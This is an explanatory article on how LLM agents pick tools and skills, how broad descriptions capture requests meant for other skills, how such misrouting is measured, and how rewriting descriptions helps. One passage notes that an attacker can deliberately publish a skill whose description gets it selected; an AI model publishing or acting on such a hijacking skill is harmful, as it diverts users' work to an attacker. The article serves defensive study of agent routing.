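# Hijacking in LLM tool selection, and rewriting descriptions as a defence

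## How an agent chooses a tool, and how one description takes another's requests

Hijacking in tool selection happens when an AI agent sends one tool requests that belong to another. An agent connects a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) to other software, called tools, so that it can search files, query a database or send an email as well as write text. In most agents, the model chooses a tool for each request by reading a list of names and short descriptions. Different authors often write these descriptions without seeing each other's work. If one description is broad or attractively worded, the model may pick that tool for requests another tool would handle better, usually without anyone having intended it.

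A *tool* is a function that the agent can call. OpenAI's developer documentation describes function calling as a way for models to reach outside systems and data that were not in their training. For example, the weather tool in Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool* has the name get_weather, the description "Get the weather at a specific location", and two parameters, a place and a choice of Celsius or Fahrenheit. The model receives only this short entry, not the code behind it. To use the tool, the model writes its name and a value for each parameter. The surrounding program then runs the function and returns the result.

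A *skill* is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code and reference files. Its main file, SKILL.md, opens with a name and a description, and the rest of that file is the body. Anthropic set out the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published it as an open standard in December 2025. Calling a tool runs code, whereas loading a skill only adds text to what the model is reading, and the model then does the work with the tools it already has. This makes a mistaken choice of skill harder to notice. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* (Song and Wei, 2026) points out that a wrong tool call tends to end in a visible error, such as a missing parameter, while a wrong skill gives the model plausible but unsuitable instructions that it treats as authoritative.

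### One request, step by step

Take an invented office assistant with four skills:

| Skill | Description that the model reads |
|---|---|
| document-assistant | Works with documents of any kind. Use it whenever the user wants to read, summarise, extract from, convert or check a file, PDF, report or form. |
| pdf-export | Converts a finished document to PDF with the company's page layout. |
| invoice-reader | Extracts supplier, line items, tax and total from invoices. |
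| contract-review | Compares a contract with the company's standard terms and lists the clauses that differ. |

When the assistant starts up, it loads these four names and descriptions into its system prompt, the text that comes before any conversation. The bodies stay on disk. A user then writes, "Could you get the amounts out of this PDF from our paper supplier?" The model reads the request beside the four entries, judges which skill is relevant, and opens that skill's SKILL.md, which brings the body into its context. The body may point to further files, which the model can open as it needs them. Engineers call this staged loading *progressive disclosure*.

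A request's *target* is the skill it needs, which here is invoice-reader. But the user asked to get something out of a "PDF" without mentioning an invoice, and document-assistant's description covers both PDFs and extraction. A capable model can infer that a PDF of amounts from a supplier is probably an invoice, but it still has no reason to reject document-assistant, because that description doesn't rule the request out. So it loads document-assistant and follows some general advice on reading files. If invoice-reader's body contains a rule that the line items must add up to the total, the model never reads it, and the user gets a tidy but unchecked table with no error message.

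Song and Wei report a real case of this kind in a task named mario-coin-counting. Their library held a helpful skill and another, named video-frame-extraction, whose description was superficially closer to the task's wording. The agent loaded video-frame-extraction in all 26 runs.

This whole sequence depends on the description, which is only a few lines of text. *Optimizing skill descriptions*, a guide for authors who use the open Agent Skills format, puts "the entire burden of triggering" on it. But the description leaves out a lot that would help in choosing a skill. In *SkillRouter*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well systems could rank about 80,000 skills, many of them overlapping, for 75 tasks. The strongest off-the-shelf system they tried put a correct skill first for 68.0% of tasks when it could read the skills' bodies, but for only 24.0% when it had just names and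 descriptions.

The description of document-assistant could instead be: "Summarises reports, letters and meeting notes and answers questions about them. Does not cover taking figures from bills or invoices, checking contracts against standard terms, or producing PDFs." The first sentence now describes a particular job. The second is an *exclusion clause*, which lists requests the skill does not cover. *Boundary rewriting* means editing a description to separate a skill from its *near neighbours*, which are skills with very similar descriptions or requests.

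The rewrite can also exclude too much. If the clause had read "does not cover contracts", no skill would have handled a request for a two-line summary of a contract, since contract-review only compares clauses. *Skill++* (2026), which proposes a method for rewriting descriptions, treats this as the basic conflict, because a new skill is rarely selected if its description is too narrow but diverts requests from existing skills if it is too broad. Another option is to leave document-assistant's description alone and widen invoice-reader's to mention bills and supplier PDFs. That might win back this request, but it might also lead each skill's author to keep adding words to compete with the other.

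### When a search comes first

Four descriptions fit easily into a prompt, but hundreds are a problem. Anthropic says the tool definitions for a typical set of five services, including GitHub and Slack, take up about 55,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) before the agent has done anything. It also warns that Claude picks tools less accurately once more than 30 to 50 are available. Systems with large tool libraries therefore search them first and show the model only the results.

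In Anthropic's version, the model writes a search query, and the system matches it against tool names, descriptions and parameters and returns up to five tools by default. The model then reads their full definitions and chooses. This search is on by default in Anthropic's kit for building agents, with some exceptions, and OpenAI offers tool search for GPT-5.4 and later models, so the two-stage arrangement is now common. Zheng and colleagues built a similar but larger system for skills. One model turns every skill and every request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the system fetches the 20 skills closest to the request. Another model then reorders those 20.

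The *router* is the component that selects a tool. It can be the agent's own model, a separate model, or a retriever (the search component) followed by a model. The list of candidate tools is a *fixed pool* if it stays the same for every request, and a *retrieved pool* if a search fetches a new list for each request.

A skill can lose a request at either stage. Suppose the office now has 3,000 skills, and several are as general as document-assistant. For the supplier request, the search returns five general document skills. Invoice-reader ranks sixth, so the model never sees it and cannot choose it. If invoice-reader ranks third instead, it reaches the model, but the model could still pick document-assistant, as it did when there were only four skills.

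*Skill++* measured at which stage an agent loses the skills it needs. Its library grew to 731 skills, most of them picked because they resembled a skill that some request needed, and each request needed three to five skills. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, shortlisted ten skills from the whole library and then ranked them, and the top five counted as its selection. The shortlist lacked a needed skill for 58.1% of requests, and the ranking dropped one for another 5.6%. *Skill++* also tested a retriever retrained as the library grew, with the model choosing from the 50 candidates it returned. This better search moved much of the loss to the model's choice. The 50 candidates included every needed skill for 91.8% of requests, but the model still missed a needed skill in about a quarter of those.

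An exclusion clause can raise a tool's rank in searches for the thing it excludes. One of Anthropic's two search methods is BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and ignores negation. If a rewrite adds "does not cover invoices" to a document-assistant's description, the tool may rank higher in a search for invoice tools because the description now contains "invoices". The model in the next stage can read the clause correctly, so this does harm mainly when the document-assistant pushes the intended tool off the list of results.

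### Failures that resemble hijacking

An agent that fails to load the right skill may load no skill at all instead of a rival, and in some experiments this is much more common. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave agents 82 tasks and the skills those tasks needed, then added irrelevant skills to the library. Adding 1,000 skills raised the share of runs in which the agent opened no skill from 9.3% to 51.6%. The agents could still recognise the right skills. When the same models only had to choose skills, without carrying out the task, they found 73.9% of the needed ones, compared with the 27.4% they loaded while working. Agents rarely loaded an unneeded skill, however many were added. But the added skills were drawn without regard to the task, so few were plausible rivals, and this result is weak evidence about how often agents load a similar skill by mistake.

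*Skill-Use* (2026) found a similar pattern as its libraries grew. Nearly all the loss came from runs where the agent loaded no skill, and calls to a wrong skill stayed below a few percent. Those few calls clustered on skills with broad descriptions, such as test-driven-development and software-architecture, as one would expect if broad descriptions attract requests. Loading no skill is sometimes correct. According to the Agent Skills guide, a simple request like "read this PDF" may not trigger a skill, since the agent can handle it with basic tools.

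An agent can also choose the right skill and then make a mistake using it, as when it loads invoice-reader and copies the tax into the column for the total. Rewriting the descriptions to distinguish two skills more clearly would not fix that mistake. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* treats choosing the wrong tool and misusing the right one as separate problems because they have different remedies. If Claude calls tool A when the developer wanted tool B, the page attributes the error to an ambiguous description and advises saying when to use each tool as well as what it does. If Claude sends the wrong type of parameter, the page recommends a stricter definition of the inputs.

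Hijacking is hardest to distinguish from *genuine overlap*, where two skills can both serve the same request. If document-assistant's body contains good instructions for producing PDFs in the company's layout, sending a request there instead of to pdf-export does the user no harm, but a test that accepts only pdf-export will still record an error. Similar wording doesn't establish that two skills do the same thing, and different wording doesn't rule it out. Zheng and colleagues found such overlap when they collected wrong answers to train their system on. Different authors had built the same capability under different names, and filters for matching names, shared text and close meaning removed about 10% of the supposed wrong answers. *Skill++* went further and had a model read the request and both bodies before adding a similar skill to the test library, rejecting any that could replace the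 needed one. Studies that skip such a check probably count some harmless choices as hijacking.

### Accident and design

Most of the capture described so far can happen without bad intent. An author who wants a skill to work has a reason to widen its description. The Agent Skills guide tells authors to "err on the side of being pushy" and to list situations in which the user never names the subject. Its example rewrite turns "Process CSV files" into a paragraph that covers CSV, TSV and Excel files for anyone who wants to "explore, transform, or visualize the data". Earlier, the same guide says that a request to update the formulas in an Excel budget should *not* trigger a CSV skill. After the rewrite, an agent that also has an Excel skill could easily confuse the two skills.

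The guide also recommends testing with near-misses of that sort, and clarifying the boundary with adjacent capabilities when a skill triggers too often. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* warns that descriptions can be too broad as well as too narrow, and that precision matters more as the number of skills grows. But the guide's test covers one skill at a time. A skill's author may not know what else a user has installed, and a precise description can become ambiguous when someone adds a similar skill.

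*Skill++* audited 85 of the added skills that its router had selected and found that 18 had inaccurate descriptions, all of which overstated what the skill's body contained.

An attacker can capture requests deliberately in the same way, by publishing a skill whose description gets it selected, as in *Convergent Detour Hijacking* (2026). The router receives the same kind of text whether the capture is deliberate or accidental, so intent matters for choosing a defence but does not change how the selection happens.

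### Names for the same trouble

Writers have not agreed on terminology. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, Li (2026) found "skill" used for at least six different things, including program code, stored memories and small add-ons to a model's weights. The names for the failure vary as much, and their meanings differ slightly.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems*, use the term "hijack", and call overly general skills that capture requests from many others *black-hole skills*. Song and Wei prefer "skill shadowing", after the way a variable in a program can hide another of the same name. Their term is broader because it includes runs in which the crowded library leads the agent to load nothing. In *Skill++*, "routing interference" means that earlier skills lose requests after new ones are added. It includes both *substitution*,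 where a similar new skill takes the needed skill's place, and *crowding*, where other skills fill the few available slots. "Collision" can be much narrower. Anthropic's troubleshooting page uses "tool name collision" for duplicate names, and lists it as a reason Claude never calls a tool.

*Hijacking* is the most convenient general word, if it means only that a tool or skill receives requests meant for another, whether by accident or by design. It covers the mildest cases, such as document-assistant picking up a single invoice, as well as the black-hole skill that draws requests from half the library. It excludes cases where the agent loads nothing or misuses the right skill.

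## How hijacking is measured

To count hijacking, a tester needs a set of requests, a target for each one, and a record of what the router selected. Suppose someone writes 50 requests for each of the office assistant's four skills and runs all 200. The results fit in one table, with a row for each target and a column for each possible selection:

| Target | document-assistant | pdf-export | invoice-reader | contract-review | No skill |
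|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| document-assistant | 48 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| pdf-export | 12 | 36 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| invoice-reader | 15 | 0 | 33 | 1 | 1 |
| contract-review | 18 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 1 |

The correct selections lie on the diagonal and total 147 of 200, an overall accuracy of 73.5%. Each row shows a target's losses, so the contract-review row shows that it loses 20 of its 50 requests, 18 of them to document-assistant. A skill's captures are in its column. Document-assistant captures 12, 15 and 18 requests that belong to other skills, 45 in all.

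*Recall* is the share of a skill's own requests that reach it. *Precision* is the share of the requests reaching it that are its own. Document-assistant has a recall of 96% (48 of 50) but a precision of about 52% (48 of 93), while contract-review has a recall of 60% and a precision of 97%. Document-assistant's author is best placed to fix the hijacking, but will not notice it by testing the skill on its own requests, because 96% of them reach it. Contract-review's author sees the failures, but may already have written a good description.

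The *hijack rate* is the share of requests meant for other skills that go to the capturing skill instead. For document-assistant it is 45 of 150 requests, or 30%.

### What a narrower description does to the numbers

Suppose the author now narrows document-assistant's description, so that the skill takes only 9 of those 150 requests and the other 36 it used to take reach their targets. The narrower description also loses the skill some requests it should get, leaving it with 35 of its own 50. The hijack rate drops to 6%, precision rises to about 80% (35 of 44), and overall accuracy rises to 85%, but document-assistant's recall falls from 96% to 70%.

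Accuracy improves because the 36 requests gained outnumber the 13 lost. This improvement depends on testing every skill equally often. Suppose users asked for document-assistant's kind of work ten times as often, so that its row held 500 requests while the other rows still held 50. With the same rates in every row, the rewrite would lower accuracy from 89% to 75%, while the hijack rate would still fall from 30% to 6%. The rewrite would misroute more requests overall on that traffic, but a tester who saw only the 89% would not know that the other three skills had been losing 30% of their requests to document-assistant.

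The effect of the 13 lost requests also depends on what handles them. The user may not notice if the agent uses its basic tools, but if contract-review picks them up, the rewrite has only shifted the hijacking to another tool.

The same captures give very different percentages under different denominators:

| Captures by document-assistant as a share of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| requests meant for other skills | 45/150 = 30% | 9/150 = 6% |
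| all requests | 45/200 = 22.5% | 9/200 = 4.5% |
| all errors | 45/53 = 85% | 9/30 = 30% |
| requests it received | 45/93 = 48% | 9/44 = 20% |

Without a stated denominator, a hijack rate of 30% could describe this skill before or after the rewrite. For example, Chen, Yu and colleagues report a fall in hijacking from 22.4% to 4.1%, but their abstract gives no denominator.

Dividing by the number of requests meant for other skills keeps the result independent of the capturing skill's own popularity, but it can make serious capture look trivial in a large library. In a library with 500 skills and 50 requests for each, a skill that takes half the requests meant for two near neighbours, and none from any other skill, has a hijack rate of 0.2%, compared with 50% if only the requests meant for those two neighbours are counted.

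### The measures that studies report

Few studies publish the whole table. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) come close in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*. They tested an enterprise chat agent at Microsoft and collected each skill's false positives (requests it received but shouldn't have) and false negatives (requests it should have received but didn't). They summarised selection with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low. In the office example, narrowing document-assistant raises its F1 from 67% to 74%, but F1 alone doesn't show that precision rose and recall fell.

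Systems that search a library return a ranked list, so testers use other measures for them. For example, a request to pull the figures from a bill and return them as a PDF in the company's layout needs both invoice-reader and pdf-export. The router might rank invoice-reader first, document-assistant second and pdf-export twelfth.

- *First choice correct*, or Hit@1, asks whether the top-ranked skill is a right one. Zheng and colleagues count any needed skill, so this request scores 1.
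- *Recall among the top K* is the share of needed skills in the first K places. With K at 10, this request scores one half.
- *Full coverage at K* asks whether every needed skill is in the first K places, or in the selection if the router picks a set. This request scores 0.

The gap between these measures can be large. *SkillsVote* (2026) reports a 1,000-skill test in which Zheng and colleagues' *SkillRouter* put a needed skill first for 84.0% of requests but had full coverage at 10 for only 62.7%. Coverage was 100% for requests that needed a single skill and 45.1% for those that needed several.

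Precision among the top K should be compared with its maximum possible value. If each request has one target, the maximum for a list of five is 20%, so the 19.5% that *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) gives for the top five in one of its tests is almost perfect.

Of the list measures, only precision depends on which other skills are on the list, and it counts harmless extras the same as harmful ones. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) adds a count of how often the top three include a marked sibling, which is a skill from the right family that is wrong for the request. It also reports CleanHit, the share of requests for which the list has the right skill and no marked sibling. On one set of requests, a retriever called R3-Skill found the right skill for 89.3% of requests but also returned the sibling for 88.1%, so its CleanHit was only 4.4%. On another set, its recall was 97.3% and its CleanHit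 was 87.5%.

Some measures detect instability or ambiguity instead of errors. *SkillSeam* (Kang, 2026) pairs requests for the same operation in different words, such as recording an expense and logging a purchase. A *route flip* occurs when the two requests go to different skills. Flips can be counted without deciding which skill is right, but the count misses a skill that captures both wordings every time.

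An *ownership conflict* occurs when two skills claim the same operation. In Kang's audits, a model reads the skills' claims and must say yes or no to whether they conflict. The audits test how clear the library is, and they reveal far more conflicts than ordinary tasks do.

*SkillAxe* (2026) scores a description without making any selections. It extracts the phrases describing when a skill should and shouldn't activate, turns them into lists of numbers, and measures how far each negative phrase lies from the nearest positive one. This takes little compute and could flag a muddled description early. But the method doesn't run a router, so a good score doesn't show that requests go to the right place.

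### What accuracy and task success conceal

Kang replaced clear yes-or-no triggers in skill descriptions with bland labels. The number of tasks with a routing conflict rose from 3 of 32 to 30 of 32, but task accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. The agents loaded 3.7 times as much skill text and still mostly finished the work, so the change would have seemed minor if only task completion had been measured.

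Capable models can also succeed without the skill they were meant to use. When Liu and colleagues added 1,000 irrelevant skills to the library of Claude Opus 4.6, the share of needed skills that it loaded fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, but its success rate over three attempts fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. The agents seldom loaded a rival skill instead, so few of the selection failures hidden by the success rate were hijackings. Success rates could also hide hijacking if the wrong skill's instructions did little damage.

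An average can also hide hijacking that affects only one task. If an agent always loads the wrong skill for one task in a benchmark of 100 equally weighted tasks, the average falls by at most one point, but a user who needs that task done never gets the right skill. Readers can notice this only if the losses for each target appear beside the average.

### Labels with only one right answer

A selection counts as an error only if someone labelled a different skill as the target. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Router Within* that the labels missed adequate skills on all three public benchmarks they used. One library held two skills named mcp-builder, from different authors, but the label listed only one. Another contained a near-copy of a labelled chemistry skill, with an identical description.

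Chen, Wang and colleagues scored each system twice. The raw score accepted only the labelled skills. For the adjusted score, GPT-5.6 Sol compared each unlabelled choice with every labelled skill, once in each order, and the choice earned credit if it won at least as often as it lost. On Zheng and colleagues' 75 requests, this raised the score of a standard setup, in which the model picks from 20 retrieved names and descriptions, by 36.0 points to 90.7%. Their proposed router, scored the same way, gained 25.3 points and reached 94.7%. Its lead shrank from about 15 points to 4 because most of the apparent difference came from which acceptable skill each system chose.

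The judge also makes mistakes. The researchers labelled 200 of its comparisons without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on whether to give credit in 171. The judge gave credit slightly too often, granting it in 19 cases where they would not and withholding it in 10 where they would have given it. Even so, when a library has many duplicates, an adjusted score is probably much more accurate than a raw one. If a similar check found that document-assistant had served 10 of its 45 captured requests well, its hijack rate would be 23% instead of 30%.

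Some labels for the correct tool are doubtful. For tests on ToolBench, a collection of about 16,000 tools, Zhou and colleagues treated the first tool call in a model's recorded attempt as the correct answer and did not verify each label by hand. For the Microsoft agent, by contrast, product and engineering experts wrote 372 test requests and could mark more than one skill as correct.

### Invented requests and chosen rivals

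Testers rarely have enough real requests, so they write some or have a model write them. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes requests built to match one skill unambiguously. This makes the labels reliable but excludes the vague requests that hijacking is most likely to affect. A test set built this way would probably not include "Could you get the amounts out of this PDF from our paper supplier?"

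Requests written from a skill's own text create a different problem. They tend to reuse its words, so a router can match on vocabulary rather than on what the user needs. Zheng and colleagues told the model that wrote their training requests not to reveal the skill's name, which helps, but other telling words can still appear. The risk is greatest when someone is testing a rewrite, because requests based on either the old or the new description favour that version's wording. Requests from people who have read neither would be fairer.

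Results from Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the source of the requests can matter a lot. On a benchmark of conversational requests written by Claude, *SkillRouter*'s retriever ranked a correct skill first for 74.2% of requests, against 37.9% for BM25, a word-matching formula. On tasks taken from reasoning and coding benchmarks, the retriever scored 24.6% and BM25 48.2%. The skill documents also differed, so the wording of the requests explains only part of the change.

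The choice of rivals matters at least as much. *Demystifying Agent Skills* used a small retrieval model to match tasks to skill descriptions. In a pool of 100 skills, the model ranked the right one first 84.1% of the time when the rivals were chosen at random, but only 53.4% of the time when they were similar. With similar rivals and a pool of only five skills, the figure was 70.5%. A test with random rivals can therefore make a large library look safer than a small library of similar skills.

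### Position in the list

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied how models choose between interchangeable tools. The researchers built ten groups of five tools, for jobs such as translation and weather forecasting, and wrote 100 requests per group that any of the five could serve. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once. An unbiased model would choose each position a fifth of the time.

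The measure of position bias is half the sum of the absolute differences between each position's share of choices and one fifth. It is 0 when a model chooses every position equally often and 0.8 when it always takes the first tool. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.50, GPT-4.1 mini 0.42 and Qwen3 235B 0.17. Models also favoured certain tools wherever they appeared in the list, and position mattered more when there was no clear favourite. These models are now old, and the experiment shows how they chose between equally suitable tools, not that a good position can beat a clearly better description.

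Newer evidence is mixed, and most of it doesn't involve tools. *Maya a1* (2026) rotated lists of three to five answer options, and the model Gemma 4 31B changed its answer on 0% to 2.4% of items. Those lists were short and the model nearly always answered correctly, so position could have little effect. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that the preference for early positions grew with the number of candidates, until most models' answers clustered near the front of a list of 160. The pattern remained when the researchers reversed the numbering, so a preference for low numbers alone doesn't explain it.

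*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested the effect of shuffling an alphabetical list of tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro's task accuracy rose from 20.5% to 22.7%, but performance barely changed on the tasks where tools were useful, so the result is weak evidence about how models choose between tools.

If position affects selection in long tool lists as it does in the long lists in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, an experiment that adds skills may measure the effect of changed positions as well as that of added competition. Shuffling or rotating the list separates the two effects but requires several runs per request.

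### Chance

Many of these tests are small. A hijack rate of 45 in 150 has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, assuming independent requests. The difference between pdf-export's 12 losses and contract-review's 18 could easily be due to chance. With the 75 requests that Zheng and colleagues used, the margin on a score of 74% is about 10 points. Rerunning the same requests shows whether the router is consistent, but it doesn't broaden the sample.

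Model outputs vary between runs too. Zhou and colleagues repeated their rewriting and testing three times, and the standard deviation of a skill's F1 change averaged 0.78 points. The email skill's three results, measured against a common baseline, were +0.6, +1.3 and −0.2. They tested the human-written descriptions only once, so a comparison with those is somewhat noisier.

Comparing the same requests before and after a change gives a more sensitive test. The exact McNemar test, which Kang uses, ignores requests whose outcome stayed the same and treats each of the others as a fair coin toss. In the experiment with bland labels, 27 tasks moved into conflict and none moved out. If the change had no effect, the probability of a split this uneven would be 2 × (1/2)^27, or about one in 67 million. In the office example, narrowing document-assistant corrects 36 requests and spoils 13. A split at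 least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

### When the router selects nothing

Accuracy does not distinguish between a request that loads no skill and one that loads the wrong skill. If 20 of document-assistant's 45 captured requests had loaded nothing, accuracy would still be 73.5%, but the hijack rate would fall to 17%. In its library-size test, *Skill-Use* labels each run as correct, wrong or none. Liu and colleagues report a *zero-load rate*, the share of runs in which the agent opens no skill.

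Some tests don't allow the model to decline. In one test, Chen, Wang and colleagues restricted the model's answer to the numbers on a menu of skills, so it had to pick one. Such a test may record a capture where a working agent would have loaded no skill and carried on.

Requests that need no skill should have their own row in the table. *Skill-Use* includes 53 tasks that share a skill's topic but don't need its procedure, and it measures how often a model avoids loading that skill. Of the six models tested, those that used skills best on ordinary tasks tended to load the skill more often on these tasks. Without this row, a router that always loads a skill can score well. Chen, Wang and colleagues ran two search-based routers of this kind on the ordinary *Skill-Use* tasks, all of which need a skill. The routers loaded the correct one 80.0% and 89.7% of the time, compared with 65.0% to 86.4%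 for four large models that could choose to load nothing.

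## What theory says a rewritten description can fix

Rewriting a description can only correct mistakes that the description causes. A router can also misread a good description, and sometimes two skills suit a request equally well, so there is no mistake to correct. *Skills Know Their Neighbors* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple mathematical model that separates these cases.

### Capabilities and documents

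In the theory, a skill's capability is its *executable region*, the set of requests that an agent can complete using the skill. The region depends on both the skill's instructions and the LLM following them. A stronger LLM may succeed with a skill where a weaker one fails, so upgrading the agent's LLM can enlarge the region even though the description stays the same.

The skill's *document*, the text that the router reads, describes that region incompletely. Wang and colleagues give the example of two skills whose documents both mention flights, airports and dates. One looks up a single flight and the other counts the flights on a route. Suppose both had the description "Answers questions about flights", and a user asked how many flights go from Boston to Denver on Mondays. If a skill is labelled 1 when it can answer and 0 when it can't, even an ideal reader of that description could only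 estimate the chance that the label is 1, say 0.5.

*Document error* is the gap between the truth and this ideal estimate, and it is 0.5 for either skill. *Retriever error* is the gap between the ideal estimate and the real system's score. If the system scores both skills at 0.9, its retriever error is 0.4. The total error is then 0.9 for the skill that can't answer, because the two errors add up, but only 0.1 for the skill that can, because they mostly cancel. The sum of the two errors is therefore the maximum total error. A better retriever can remove the 0.4, but the document error of 0.5 remains until somebody changes the text.

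### The lower bound

Suppose two skills have identical documents, and a share D of all requests can succeed with exactly one of them. Wang and colleagues prove that any scorer that reads only the request and the document has an error of at least D/2, averaged over the two skills.

Because the two skills have identical documents, the scorer must give both the same score, a, between 0 and 1. On a request that only one skill can serve, the error is 1 − a for that skill and a for the other. These errors add up to 1 whatever a is, so their average is one half. Such requests make up a share D of the total, and the error on the others can't be less than zero, so the overall average error is at least D/2. If D is 0.4, for example, the average is at least 0.2.

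This is an error in scores, not a count of wrong choices. A router that broke the tie at random would misroute about 20 of those 100 requests. A router that always chose the first skill on the list could misroute from none to 40, depending on how many of the 40 needed the second skill.

A larger model or more training cannot get around the bound, because the distinction is missing from what the router reads. A rewrite can supply it, but the router could also use past results or read the skills' bodies, which made a large difference in Zheng and colleagues' ranking test. *CompSkill* (2026) fitted a search index to experience from earlier runs and tested it on 180 tasks that needed a guide to a particular database. The fitted index supplied the wrong guide to the right database 16 times, compared with 37 for ordinary similarity search. Fitting it with a different model gave almost no improvement,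 with 35 such errors.

The bound also depends on the router reading less than the agent later uses, which is usually true of skills because of progressive disclosure. If two skills are identical in every file, they complete the same requests, so D is zero and the bound disappears.

### When descriptions differ a little

Real descriptions are rarely identical. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) measured word overlap in a library of 164 skills, on a scale from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. The median skill scored 0.15 against its closest neighbour, and 90% of skills scored no more than about 0.26. But this is a single library whose maintainers had added pointers between some similar skills, and mixed public collections contain more duplicates. Word overlap also misses synonyms. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*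 includes the pair "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", which have the same function but share no words.

Once two documents differ at all, the proof no longer applies, because the scorer can give them different scores. But the difference still has to be informative. When *Skill++* changed only the names of 81 clashing skills, using more specific names increased the number of requests for which every needed skill was selected by 11, while adding a meaningless unique suffix reduced it by one.

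*EvoDS* (2026), which describes a data-science agent, has a model that covers near ties. Each tool has a true usefulness for the request, the router sees that usefulness with some random noise, and it picks the tool that looks best. With K tools, a margin Δ between the best tool and the next, and noise with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong choice is at most

(K − 1) × exp(−Δ² / 4σ²).

For ten tools, the chance of error is at most about 0.1% at a margin of six standard deviations and 16% at a margin of four. Below a margin of about three, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which is no use. For two tools, the same assumptions give an exact error rate. The router errs 8% of the time at a margin of two standard deviations, 24% at one, and close to 50% as the margin approaches zero.

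Rewriting a description to widen the margin can help, as can using a better router to reduce the noise. The exact percentages are not very reliable, though, because the model treats the noise on each tool as independent. A router that misinterprets a request will probably misjudge two similar tools in the same way.

Wang and colleagues report a near tie from a medical benchmark. The request was to correct a QT interval, a timing taken from a heart trace, using Bazett's formula. A strong retriever gave the calculator for Rautaharju's formula a similarity of 77.79% and the Bazett calculator 77.66%, so the wrong one ranked first. The documents differed mainly in the formula they named, and the request specified which formula to use, so the text did contain the distinction. This looks more like retriever error than document error, though a rewrite that made the formula more prominent might still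 have fixed it. An improvement in selection after a rewrite therefore doesn't prove that the old description lacked the necessary information, because a better retriever might have done as well with the original.

### Hubs in similarity search

Some retriever error may come from the geometry of the search. A retriever turns each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, which marks a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Common embeddings have between 384 and 3,072 dimensions (Lopez Fune, 2026, *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*). In such spaces, a few points can become near neighbours of very many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call this *hubness* and the popular points *hubs*.

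A point's count is the number of other points that have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, because every point has exactly k neighbours in its list, so when hubs appear in more lists, other points must appear in fewer. Some of those, the *antihubs*, appear in few lists or none. With 10,000 points scattered evenly at random and k set to 5, the skewness of the counts (zero if they are symmetrical) rose from 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. A point near the centre of the data tends to be closer to all the others, which makes it more likely to appear in their lists. Across 50 real datasets, the number of dimensions and the skewness had a correlation of 0.62, though the effect seemed weaker than in random data.

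A general description may not be enough to make a black-hole skill a hub near the centre. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, found that general passages were not especially prone to being hubs. Their collection of 100,000 finance and biomedical passages did contain natural hubs. But when they measured how many test queries would retrieve each of 1,500 definitions and overviews, the results barely distinguished these from random passages. The separation score was 0.518, where 0.5 is chance, and a second collection gave 0.514. Madhu, Bui and colleagues (2026) do argue, in *HypRAG*, that a query about a subtopic can return documents about its parent topic, because ordinary embeddings represent broad and narrow topics poorly together.

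None of these studies measured hubness in a tool library. *PORTS* (2026) found that the embeddings of tool documentation form more clearly separated clusters than those of general text, so results for documents may not apply to tools.

If a tool turned out to be a hub, rewriting its description would be an indirect remedy. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) divides the usual corrections into *centring*, which addresses the advantage of central points, and *scaling*, which reweights items to counter their uneven popularity. Neither changes the text, whereas a new description would move the tool's embedding, and its author couldn't tell from the wording alone whether the move had helped. Hubness also matters only when the pool of tools is retrieved, since a model reading a fixed list doesn't search for nearest neighbours.

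### When both skills can do the job

Wang and colleagues count any skill that can complete a request as a correct choice, so requests that several skills can complete add nothing to D. If "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total" work equally well, D is zero for the pair, and a rewrite has no routing error to remove. Inventing a difference between the two skills might lower a hijack rate that accepts only one skill as correct, but it wouldn't help users.

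Skills often overlap only partially. In the model, a skill's ideal exclusion clause covers the requests that near neighbours can serve but the skill itself can't, so an author has to know the neighbours to write it. If document-assistant and pdf-export can both produce a PDF in the company's layout, that request belongs in neither skill's exclusion clause, and the two skills would still compete for it even if both descriptions were perfectly accurate.

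Somebody has to make a decision about the library instead. They could merge the skills, which Liu and colleagues mention as a response to overlapping tools, along with filtering some out. They could also split the work so that each skill has a separate job, or keep both skills and assign the shared requests to one. In that last case, the other skill's description would exclude work it can do. This involves rewriting too, but the description records a decision that the author could not have worked out from the skills' capabilities.

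Whether two skills overlap depends on what counts as success. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) takes the view of a user who installed a skill and expects its particular behaviour. It checks the skill's *core functions*, the requirements in its text that a competent model wouldn't meet without it. In one case, the researchers added a similar skill to a project under the name checkpoint-2. The model used it instead of the installed one, committed the work and named no skill in its reply. The two skills were interchangeable, and nothing went wrong, if success only means saving the work. But if success includes the installed skill's core functions, the skills' executable regions may differ, in which case a clearer description could help.

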